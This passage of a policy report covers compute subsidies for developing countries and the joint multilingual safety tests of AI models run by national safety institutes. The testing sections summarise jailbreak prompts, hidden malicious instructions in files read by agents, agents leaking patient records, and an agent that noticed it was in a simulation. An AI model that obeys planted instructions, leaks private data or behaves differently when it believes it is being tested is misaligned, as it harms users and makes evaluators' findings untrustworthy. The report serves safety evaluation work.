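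A provider can also subsidise the use of a finished model. A health ministry could then run a telephone advice line without employing anyone who can train a model, but the provider could change or retire the model the advice line relies on. Many governments can also buy such products themselves. *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (Chia and Ohlenburg, 2026) puts public procurement in low- and middle-income countries at about $5.4 trillion a year, or 13 per cent of GDP on average. AI products account for a small share of this, though Chia and Ohlenburg expect that share to grow.

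### What a million GPU-hours costs and what it can do

A year has 8,760 hours, so about 114 GPUs running without a break for a year would supply a million GPU-hours. Real clusters lose time to repairs and gaps between jobs. If the GPUs are busy 70 per cent of the time, the same output needs about 163 of them.

Users of India's subsidised compute scheme pay about 65 rupees per GPU-hour, Sahdev reports, so a million GPU-hours cost them 65 million rupees, or roughly $700,000. Takshashila puts the subsidy at up to 40 per cent. At the full 40 per cent, the unsubsidised price would be about 108 rupees, and the government would be contributing nearly $500,000 per million GPU-hours. Users elsewhere may pay much more. A million GPU-hours would cost them $2.5 million at an assumed commercial price of $2.50 an hour.

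A rule of thumb gives the amount of computation needed to train a language model. Multiply the number of parameters, which are the model's adjustable internal settings, by the number of tokens, which are the words or word-pieces in the training text, and then by six. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to correct the model afterwards. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens:

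6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² operations

In training, a chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, around 40 per cent of its rated speed. That is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the training run takes about 33,000 GPU-hours. It would cost about $24,000 at the Indian price or $83,000 at $2.50 an hour. A million GPU-hours would be enough for thirty such runs.

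Real projects use more compute than the formula estimates because teams run experiments, repeat failed runs and lose time to faults. Meta reports using about 1.46 million GPU-hours to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, about three times the 500,000 the formula gives. A recipient planning to train its own model should therefore allow a generous margin.

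A model of this size can run on one chip and do useful work in translation or summarising, but it is far from the frontier. Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, but California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which can serve as a minimum. On the assumptions above, reaching that threshold takes about 69 million GPU-hours, or 7,900 chips running for a year, and the leading models of 2026 probably used much more. A grant of a million GPU-hours would supply less than 1.5 per cent of the compute needed to reach the threshold, so it would not make the recipient a competitor of the frontier companies.

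The same grant supports much more work if the recipient only wants to adapt or run models. It would cover about 93 fine-tuning jobs that each used 64 chips for a week. Running an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations per token. If a chip runs the model at a tenth of its training speed, it produces about 2,500 tokens a second, or 18,000 replies of 500 tokens each in an hour. A million GPU-hours would then produce 18 billion replies, ignoring the compute needed to process the questions. A farm advice service with 50 million users could give each of them almost one reply a day for a year.

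These sums also depend on the chip. Nvidia's newer B200 does more than twice as much training work in an hour as an H100, while an older chip may do a fraction of the H100's work. If a promise doesn't name the chip, the provider could meet its quota with old hardware.

### India's compute portal

India's scheme is the main evidence of what happens when a government makes compute cheap. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years. More than 40 per cent of the budget goes to compute subsidies, according to an analysis that Sahdev cites. Private companies supply the chips, and users apply for access through an online portal that opened in March 2025.

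According to Takshashila, start-ups must have official recognition and experience in AI to qualify. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (at least five papers with at least five citations each) or an equivalent record. Small businesses and government bodies can also apply. All applicants must submit documents and a detailed project proposal. Requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours are approved automatically in a monthly round, and a committee reviews larger ones.

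By February 2026 the portal offered around 40,000 chips, but it had just over 300 users and only 15,114 chips (about 38 per cent) were in use. Takshashila suggests that bureaucratic delays may be the reason. In its view, the subsidy removes a financial barrier but the vetting adds an administrative one.

The numbers fit this explanation, but they also fit others. The chips in use average about 50 per user. Fifty chips would use up a 5,000-GPU-hour approval in just over four days, so a few large teams probably held most of the chips and the typical user had very few. Small teams may have given up on the paperwork or lacked the data and staff to use more. Suppliers may also have committed some of the 40,000 chips without yet installing them. Meanwhile, the ministry in charge was planning to add another 25,000.

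By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is an average of about 39,000 GPU-hours per project, a little more than the training run in the example above. The total is small relative to the hardware, since the more than 38,000 chips Sahdev reports for the same month could deliver 9.3 million GPU-hours in about ten days.

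This comparison may exaggerate how idle the chips were, because ANI lists another 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, and these may have separate and much bigger allocations. It may also understate idleness, because a sanctioned hour is only permission to use a chip, and some teams may not have used theirs. The government also counts 62 AI prototypes and 20 deployed solutions among the mission's results, but it is unknown how many of them would exist without the subsidy.

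In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that 14 companies had won bids to supply the mission and were likely to also sell capacity abroad. Foreign customers could use chips that would otherwise sit idle and help pay for the data centres. But if they paid more, suppliers could divert chips to them from subsidised users.

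India paid for this scheme itself, so no foreign provider was using the compute to win a commitment. The scheme is still relevant to negotiations because it shows that many chips can be on offer while little work is done on them. A government that accepts a promise of 10,000 chips could meet its side of the bargain in full while its researchers wait for a committee to approve their requests. It would do better to negotiate over the GPU-hours that users receive, with a deadline for approving requests.

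### Pooled schemes and grants in Africa

Italy's offer to Africa is much smaller than India's domestic scheme. In February 2026 Italy announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 innovators working on climate resilience, food security and voice technology in local languages. The hours come from Cineca, the Italian university consortium that runs the Leonardo supercomputer. The average grant is about 11,500 GPU-hours, slightly more than one of the week-long fine-tuning jobs described above would use. Crane AI Labs, an African company, has used Leonardo to process Luganda, a language spoken in Uganda, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global*.

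The Embassy of Italy in Kenya presented the grant as part of the Mattei Plan, Italy's programme for closer ties with Africa, and announced it alongside an Italian company's investment fund and start-up programme. The announcement mentions no safety standard or export control that an African government would adopt in return. Italy may hope for goodwill and business, but the grant looks like aid combined with commercial promotion.

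In March 2026, the university expected to open Cape Town's pooled cluster within 12 months. The target is about 100 active users in the first year and 300 across at least five institutions by the end of the third. These numbers are small for a continent but seem realistic, given that an older research cloud at the same university, which mainly serves astronomers, has more than 600 active users after over a decade. The new project will also hire four technical staff and train students and researchers, so it will pay for some of the skills needed to keep the chips in use.

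On 2 October 2026, UNDP signed a partnership with the GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade association. *GSMA partners with UNDP to boost Africa's AI ecosystem* (Tanner) reports that the two will improve access to compute for priority AI pilots, connect African developers with practical projects and look for ways to keep successful services running. The partnership is a plan to cooperate and does not grant a fixed number of GPU-hours. The mobile operators' main contribution may be access to their customers, since a farm advice service in a local language is useful only if it reaches people's phones.

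Africa's known need for compute to train models is small compared with the supply that companies have announced. Tsado and Miller estimate that the continent's researchers and smaller companies have an unmet demand of 7 million GPU-hours for training over three years, which about 270 chips in constant use could supply. Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, plans to install 12,000 chips with Nvidia. These could deliver 105 million GPU-hours a year, or about 45 times the annual shortfall. Tsado and Miller's estimate leaves out the compute needed to run models, and demand would grow if prices fell.

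Tsado and Miller also say that many African data centre operators have under-used racks. Shortage and idle capacity can coexist because the researchers who want chips can't afford them, and investors can't tell how many customers a lower price would attract. A subsidy for users would address this problem more directly than building another data centre. The table compares the quantities.

| Use or scheme | GPU-hours |
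|---|---|
| Limit for automatic approval in India | 5,000 |
| Average Italian grant to an African innovator | 11,500 |
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens | 33,000 |
| Average approved project in India, August 2026 | 39,000 |
| Italy's whole grant | 1.5 million |
| Africa's unmet demand for training over three years | 7 million |
| All approved projects in India, August 2026 | 9.3 million |
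| A training run at California's frontier threshold | 69 million |
| India's 38,000 chips running for a year | 333 million |

### Cash, open-weight models and falling prices

A country with something to trade should ask for whatever it values most, which may not be compute. The main alternative is cash, which the recipient can spend on compute or anything else. At $2.50 an hour, a grant of a million GPU-hours is worth $2.5 million. With that much cash, a language institute could buy 400,000 GPU-hours and still have $1.5 million for engineers, recordings of native speakers and a backup generator. Cash is less useful where export controls or long queues prevent the recipient from buying chips. Donors may also prefer to give compute because they can meter its use and a finance ministry can't divert it to unrelated spending, such as roads.

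Sahdev doubts that governments should subsidise compute. He argues that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls sharply each year because large companies compete to reduce it, so a subsidy mostly helps the recipient reach that level a few years sooner. Falling prices also reduce the value of a promise to supply compute over several years. Suppose a provider offers a million GPU-hours a year for five years, and the market price starts at $2.50 per hour and falls by 30 per cent a year. At the starting price, the offer is worth $12.5 million, but the recipient could buy the same hours for about $6.9 million by paying the market price each year.

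His argument works best for a fixed task, such as translating between Hindi and Tamil at today's quality. A researcher who wants to study the newest models gains less from falling prices, because those models keep getting bigger. Getting compute a few years sooner can also be valuable, since a graduate student who can't get chips during her doctorate won't benefit from cheap ones five years later.

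Open-weight models weaken the case for subsidising training in particular. A recipient that can download a good model does not need to use 33,000 GPU-hours, or a million, to build a similar one.

Open-weight models reduce the amount of compute a country needs and shift most of the need from training a model to adapting and running it. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that an openly licensed system can remain out of reach for most people because the data, computing infrastructure and expertise needed to operate it are concentrated elsewhere. The report recommends a strategy for public-interest compute that covers fine-tuning and running models as well as developing them.

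### Electricity, skills and data

Half of the people in Africa lack reliable electricity, according to UNDP, but whether power should come before chips depends on the size of the project. If each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 114 chips need about 150 kilowatts day and night, which many university campuses with a dependable grid connection could supply. Relying on solar power alone would be harder. The panels planned for Cape Town should generate 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year, enough to run about 20 chips on the same assumption.

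A national data centre is a much harder problem. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, announced a geothermal-powered project worth more than $1 billion at Olkaria in Kenya. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) calls it a case study in how large deals can run into trouble over power availability, policy direction and public interest. A donor that wanted to pay for chips in such a project would first have to make sure that somebody was paying for the power supply.

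Skilled workers are scarce as well. UNDP says that Africa imports most of the labour needed to install data centres, and Tsado and Miller list shrinking training budgets among the reasons that chips go under-used. Neither estimates how much more the existing chips would be used if staff were better trained. India's low utilisation, despite its large technology industry, suggests that training alone would not solve the problem.

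The case for putting data first is clearest for languages. India has 22 official scheduled languages and hundreds of others, and Sahdev regards this variety as the country's real advantage in AI. Most of the world's languages have nothing close to a trillion tokens of digital text, so data can limit training more than compute does. If a team has only 100 million tokens in its language, training an 8-billion-parameter model on them once takes about three GPU-hours. The team could try a hundred variations for the price of a cheap laptop, but a larger collection of text and speech would help it much more.

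Dennis and colleagues also favour starting with basic digital infrastructure. They describe funding for it, and for AI applications that serve development goals, as promising and low-risk for donors who want to promote growth. Better electricity and internet connections remain useful even if AI proves less useful than expected. But they are less suitable as bargaining goods, because a provider can't switch off a power line or an undersea cable without hurting hospitals and businesses that had no part in the agreement.

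### The argument for adoption over industrial policy

The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, published a broader challenge in November 2026. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) argues that governments with high public debt have little room for costly AI industrial policies and often measure the policies' full effect on the budget poorly. He sees a better opportunity in adopting AI, by improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses can use it productively. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, similarly argues that the real gains come from "adoption and diffusion" and that racing to build the biggest model would be futile for poorer countries, according to Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*.

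Their advice seems right for a government deciding how to spend its own money, and the figures above support it. A single training run at the frontier threshold would cost about $170 million at $2.50 an hour, excluding salaries and failed attempts, and the resulting model would soon be out of date.

It applies less directly to compute that a foreign provider pays for, since the recipient then risks little of its own budget. But free chips still need buildings, power and staff, and governments tend to underestimate these costs. The recipient also makes a commitment in return. If it trades its one valuable concession, such as inspecting cargo for smuggled chips, for compute it can't use, it has nothing left to offer for something better. Adopting AI also takes compute, because a hospital that uses AI every day has to run the model somewhere.

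Supporters of subsidised compute can reasonably point to local languages. A large company has little commercial reason to perfect a model for a few million poor speakers, so a local team may have to do the work, as Crane AI Labs did with Luganda. But fine-tuning for one language usually takes only thousands or tens of thousands of GPU-hours, and Italy's whole grant would cover about 140 such projects at 11,000 GPU-hours each. Local-language work therefore justifies a modest programme with plenty of money for data, but gives little reason to build a national data centre.

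Steady access to compute helps build research capacity, because researchers learn by trying something, looking at the result and trying again. In 2024, UNDP's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* reported that a developer in a G7 country could make a new attempt at training a model every 30 minutes, while an African counterpart might wait up to six days. Over 90 days, that allows 4,320 attempts for the first developer and 15 for the second. Six days is the worst case, and nobody makes useful changes around the clock, but even a tenfold gap would hold back a student's work. Trained researchers are also the people a country would send to a joint safety test. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend investing in local evaluation and audit before a country adopts AI systems as public goods, and this work also needs some compute.

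Advocates of independence want developing countries to own compute, not just have access to it. UNDP warns that if Africa does not own the foundations of its digital economy, it will "continually pay rent to those who do". This argument favours owning chips over receiving cloud credits or free use of finished models, which leave the recipient dependent on the provider. Owning chips does not remove the dependence entirely, because replacements still come from the same few foreign companies. A government that cares most about independence should still ask for its own machines, or for vouchers that work with several cloud companies, even if it gets fewer GPU-hours.

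## Joint safety tests and shared testing facilities

A government with two or three AI testers can't examine every model its citizens use, even if a provider gives it the compute. It could test a model alongside other countries, send staff to a facility that several countries share, divide the testing with partners, accept a partner's results, or ask a developer for access before release. Proposals often treat these five arrangements as one, although a country can have any of them without the others.

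### Five ways to share the work

The table shows what each arrangement could give a country with few testers. A threshold here means the level of risk at which a government or developer would restrict a model.

| Arrangement | Tests in its languages | Trained staff | Early warning | Evidence for its own rules | A voice in thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing exercise | Yes, if it supplies speakers | A few people | Little, if the model is already public | Some | Only over that exercise's scoring rules |
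| Standing shared facility | If members pay for them | Yes, through postings | Yes, if developers give it access | Yes | If it has a seat on the board |
| Pooled testing | If some member takes on the language | In its own speciality | Through its partners | Yes, but it can't easily check partners' work | Over its own share of the work |
| Recognition of others' results | Seldom | No | Only if partners test early and share quickly | Yes, cheaply | No |
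| Pre-release access | If it brings its own tests | Yes, if it already has testers | Yes | Yes, though it may have to keep results secret | Some, through advice to the developer |

In a joint testing exercise, institutions from several countries run an agreed evaluation on the same model and compare results. Their staff keep what they have learned after the exercise ends, but a small country gets no lasting access to tools or models.

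A standing shared facility would have its own staff, compute and access to models. A small country could post two engineers there for a year and ask for a test whenever a new model became popular at home. The difficulty is deciding who should host it. *Safer together*, by the policy institute The Future Society, compares possible hosts for a joint secretariat. An office in one country would be stable but might favour that country. The UN or the OECD could offer legitimacy and a fair way of sharing costs, but would probably act slowly and find it harder to get models from companies. A testing facility would face the same choice, and the stakes would be higher if it held unreleased models.

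In pooled testing, one institute might study cyberattacks while another studies fraud in Indian languages, and each would use the other's findings. The Future Society expects this to reduce competition for scarce specialists. It also warns that institutes that rely on each other in a critical area could face serious consequences if a diplomatic dispute ended their cooperation.

Recognition means accepting another country's result instead of repeating the test. According to Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, this appeals to developers because they could test a model once and share the results with a network of institutes. A country accepting the results would need only a few officials who could interpret a test report. However, *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists several obstacles: countries tolerate different levels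 of risk, laboratories use incompatible methods, and annual certificates become outdated when developers update models every week. One initiative it describes aims to give a test run in Nairobi the same weight in New York as a local one. Most poor countries, though, would be accepting results from places like London or Singapore, where the tests may not cover their languages.

Local conditions can also change what a test result means. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that the same answer may be low-risk in one place and dangerous in another, depending on infrastructure, institutions and how local attackers behave.

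Pre-release access is the most direct source of early warning. The Eastleigh Voice's *Why Kenyans should care as the US tests AI tools* says that American tests of unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI could indirectly affect AI use in Kenya. Like Kenya, most countries benefit if the testers find a fault and the company fixes it, but they don't choose the tests and may never hear about the fault.

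By September 2026, several leading companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that these evaluators keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An institute that ran on a developer's cloud credits might not meet that standard, which is a problem for any bargain that offers compute and testing from the same company.

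### The first joint exercise

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has completed three rounds of joint testing. The third had two strands, which the table lists separately.

| Round | Models | Languages | Size of the test | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Three public benchmarks | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
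| Second, results from February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Ten | Up to 699 prompts per language | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia |
| Third, fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed agents | Nine | 156 tasks per language | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Third, cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | Not a language test | 119 tasks, ten attempts each | United Kingdom, European Union, Australia |

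The aim of the first round was to find out whether three laboratories testing the same model would get the same scores. It used three benchmarks (standard question sets), none of which measured danger. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that can't be answered from the passage, and MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that teams testing the same model on GSM8K initially got scores of 89.9 per cent in Singapore, 94.8 in Britain and 96.4 in the United States. The teams compared code and transcripts, and found that their software extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

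The gap on SQuAD 2.0 came from deliberate choices about how to prompt the model. The American team gave it detailed instructions and had it reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If a law had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only the American test. Countries would therefore have to agree on the testing method as well as the benchmark before they could safely recognise each other's results.

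Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute used worked examples in English for every language, so the test itself may have widened the gap. Members concluded that native speakers could help make later tests fairer.

### Ten languages and the problem of grading

The second round tested safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States, which had helped lead the first round, was not among them. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). Australia relied on researchers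 from a public science agency, a university and three smaller organisations, so a country doesn't need a fully staffed institute to take part.

The prompts came from three existing datasets. There were 251 attempts at jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), 148 prompts about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members translated them from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, although some languages got only part of the set. A third AI model labelled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Native speakers then checked the labels, and their decision was final when they disagreed with the model.

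On average, one model gave acceptable answers to 85.1 per cent of prompts and the other to 73.7 per cent. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English scores. They did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

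Grading was as hard as testing. The AI judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Often the judge had passed an answer because of an opening warning, even though the model then gave the harmful information.

Japan's graders checked 800 answers, 400 from each model, and found 111 unacceptable. The automated judge caught 52 of these and missed 59. It never rejected an answer that the graders accepted, so a government could trust its rejections but would need to check the answers it accepted. This is good evidence that native speakers catch failures a provider can't yet detect automatically, at least with a judge like the one in this round.

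Human reviewers were also inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers by the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It found that one question about the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense there, because the Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

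The scores are only indicative, since they come from one run per language and a small pool of graders. Vij and colleagues also didn't reveal which model earned which score, so a regulator who read that one model was much less safe than the other in Kiswahili could not tell from the published report which model it was.

### Testing agents

The third round tested agents, which can use tools such as email and banking software. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity. The European Commission announced the results in July 2025 (*AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*).

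All the tools in the fraud and leaks strand were simulated. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were honest requests that required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were honest requests with a trap, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. Members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools into eight languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included.

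The larger, closed model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller, open-weight one about 23 per cent. Even the highest average for any language, about 57 per cent, was well below the scores for conversation in the second round. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents are harder to make safe, but caution that the two rounds used different models and tasks.

The pass rate also mixed safety with competence, so the low scores don't mean that the agents behaved dangerously in every task they failed. An agent could fail without doing any harm if it refused an honest request or couldn't work the tools. Agents often failed to carry out honest tasks, at a rate of about 30 per cent in English, and some of these failures came from mistakes in translating the tools.

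This round used two AI judges, and they disagreed with humans more often than the single judge had before. Depending on the language, one differed from the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges tended to be too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders.

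Some agents also noticed that the situation wasn't real. One created a false identity and applied for an American social security number, then advised using "such simulations" responsibly. Its behaviour in the test may not show what it would do with a real application.

The cybersecurity strand used 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 generally easier tasks from another benchmark, InterCode. The testers changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Removing one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions had no significant effect, but making one model's output more random lowered its success rate.

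Two of the findings could save a small institute money. The uncertainty in the results stopped shrinking after about five attempts per task, so the other five added little. Both models also gained almost nothing from budgets above a million tokens per attempt. On Cybench, one of them hit its 2.5-million-token limit in 81 per cent of its failures, yet doubling the limit barely helped. With a limit of 2.5 million, ten attempts at each of 119 tasks could use almost 3 billion tokens per model, and retesting with different settings would use more. Five attempts per task and a million-token limit would cut the maximum to about 600 million. The saving may not carry over to newer agents, which can make better use of a long attempt.

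### The Network since 2025

During these rounds, the Network had no agreed chair between the Paris summit of February 2025 and that July, after the change of administration in Washington, according to slides by Korea AISI. In December 2025 members met in San Diego and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The new name drops "safety", and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a renewed focus on the science behind testing.

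The United States remains a member. Its standards agency, NIST (2026), said the American institute would keep advocating for "U.S. interests" and rigorous measurement in the Network's discussions. Governments also use technical forums like this one to promote the methods they prefer.

The Network has mainly produced guidance in 2026 and does not appear to have held a fourth joint test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July meeting in Seoul, where the same ten members completed their first document on good practice. The document covers choosing a benchmark, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full ability and keeping proper records. France's institute also published advice for evaluators with limited resources. It recommends that they first ask which decision a test would inform and what result would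 change that decision, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something.

Anyone can follow this guidance or read published test results, so neither has much value as a bargaining good. Places in a live exercise are scarcer, but there are none to offer if the rounds have stopped.

### What Kenya did

Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, represented the country at the Network's founding meeting, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. He said the Network would help countries share knowledge and avoid fragmented rules that could hold back innovation, KBC reported in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

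In the second round, Kenya's team graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. It found replies that mixed Kiswahili with English, answered a different question or simply repeated the prompt. In one case, a model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. The AI judge made mistakes in both directions. It classed far more answers as refusals than the Kenyan team did, but missed one that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

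Kenya did more in the third round. It wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools they needed. The ten tasks made up about one in eight of the fraud tasks, and members translated them and used them in every language. Kenya also helped analyse the cybersecurity results, though it didn't run those tests.

The two agents together passed 35 per cent of the tasks in Kiswahili. The closed model passed 51 per cent and the open-weight one 20 per cent. When the user openly asked for something harmful, the combined rate fell to 23 per cent. The closed model sometimes shared patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them. A health ministry could respond to this result by requiring an identity check before an agent opens a medical file.

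The AI judges disagreed with the Kenyan graders on close to 40 per cent of the agent tasks, compared with 5 per cent or less of the conversational answers in the second round. The comparison is rough because different models judged the two sets, but it suggests that Kenya's graders became more useful to the other members as the tests became more complicated.

Taking part cost Kenya little. The contributor lists don't give nationalities, but their order suggests that the same four Kenyans worked on both rounds. Running the full set of second-round prompts on two models produces 1,398 answers. At three minutes each, grading them would take one person about 70 hours, or two weeks, plus time for translation. Singapore ran the models, so Kenya didn't need its own chips.

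Kenya therefore gained tests in its main African language, experience for a small team and some influence over the content of the third round. It did not run the main tests itself, and neither report describes any model as unreleased. Kenya was still developing its national AI policy in 2026, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, so the findings could shape its rules, though it is unclear whether they have done so yet.

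### Networks and regional efforts in developing countries

Countries outside the Network have begun to organise their own testing. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) covers the launch of one such group at India's AI summit on 20 February 2026. Speakers called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders are research and civil society organisations, including Digital Futures Lab in India, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance and Brazil's ITS Rio. Officials from India and Kenya spoke in support, but the group isn't an association of governments.

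The group announced five projects for its first year. It will build multilingual benchmarks, classify AI harms related to gender, write guidelines for public procurement, develop evaluation methods that include effects on jobs, and test whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors. The procurement project may give the group the most influence, because a ministry with no power over a developer can still refuse to buy a product that fails a test.

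Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a problem that a laboratory elsewhere could miss. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that took the phrase literally could overlook an emergency.

Nothing announced at the launch gave the group's founders access to unreleased models or a share in a testing facility, so they will mostly find such failures after a product is in use. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras noted that several AI safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and he called for them to coordinate instead of competing. Without coordination, the same few specialists could spend their time joining networks.

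Africa also has a large new set of tests. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* describes a contest in which 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks on AI models in African languages and in mixtures of languages. The organisers verified 4,216 of them as reproducible tests, about six times the 699 prompts in the Network's second round. Because a contest favours attacks that work, its results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter problems. The regional task force that Brookings proposed for Africa could start with these tests.

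In Asia, Singapore has acted as a regional organiser. In late 2024, its media regulator and the testing organisation Humane Intelligence brought together more than 350 people from nine countries to test four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. In Latin America, ITS Rio is leading the Global South group's work on evaluation methods. These efforts all create tests and skills, but none is a standing facility with its own access to frontier models.

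### A consortium and a Network with tiers

An earlier proposal, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), would have organised testing around specialists instead of governments. A consortium of AI developers and independent evaluators would decide which tests were most urgent, delegate them to accredited evaluators and help coordinate the response when a test revealed a serious risk.

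The paper argued that the existing system wasted effort. Evaluators were few and similar, they struggled to share knowledge, and competition could push them to lower their standards. The paper listed six publicly known evaluators of large-scale risks as of September 2023, all based in the United States or Britain.

A central consortium would also reduce the number of negotiations. Suppose there are five developers, ten evaluators and 20 regulators, and each has to deal with every member of the other two groups. That makes 350 relationships (5 × 10 + 5 × 20 + 10 × 20). If each deals only with the consortium, there are 35. Small countries would gain the most, since they can't realistically negotiate with every developer.

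However, a developing country would have no seat of its own under this design. It could take part only through a local evaluator good enough to win accreditation, or as a regulator using other people's results. The consortium would provide pooled testing and perhaps recognition, but would train a country's staff only if the consortium paid for new evaluators to join.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed three tiers of membership so that the Network could admit more governments. Core members, those with established institutes, would have full votes and access to all shared resources, and would lead working groups and help run the Network. Associates, countries just beginning work on AI safety, could join working groups, use some resources and observe decisions, but not vote. Other governments, companies, universities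 and international bodies could be observers and contribute to particular projects.

The tiers would give a newcomer a realistic first step. Under the proposal, members that can't pay their own way could receive joint funding, and several countries could share a regional institute. But the secretariat's permanent posts would probably go to Britain and the United States. Kenya is already one of the Network's ten members, but strict use of these criteria could have made it an associate with no vote. An offer of "membership" in exchange for a safety commitment would therefore need to specify the tier and what a country must do to move up.

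In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, Podar, Baffour and colleagues, youth advocates from several developing countries, call on richer governments to help set up safety institutes in developing countries, with fellowships, partnerships and joint evaluations across continents. They argue that companies could otherwise move risky products to places with weak rules, as exporters of toxic waste did in the 1980s. That risk gives richer governments their own reason to pay for testers abroad. But an institute needs money for salaries every year, and it would be of limited use if AI developers refused to work with it.

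### Late results, junior partners and leaks

Critics can fairly say that tests on public models come too late. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, about three months before the first round of testing began. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall them after release.

Testing a model after its release still has some value. People in developing countries mostly use released models, and a ministry choosing a chatbot for its clinics needs to know how the current version behaves in Kiswahili. Staff who have learned to test a public model can apply the same methods to an unreleased one. These are reasons to use joint exercises for training and consumer protection, but a country that wants warning before a dangerous release should ask for pre-release access, or at least for prompt notice from somebody who has it.

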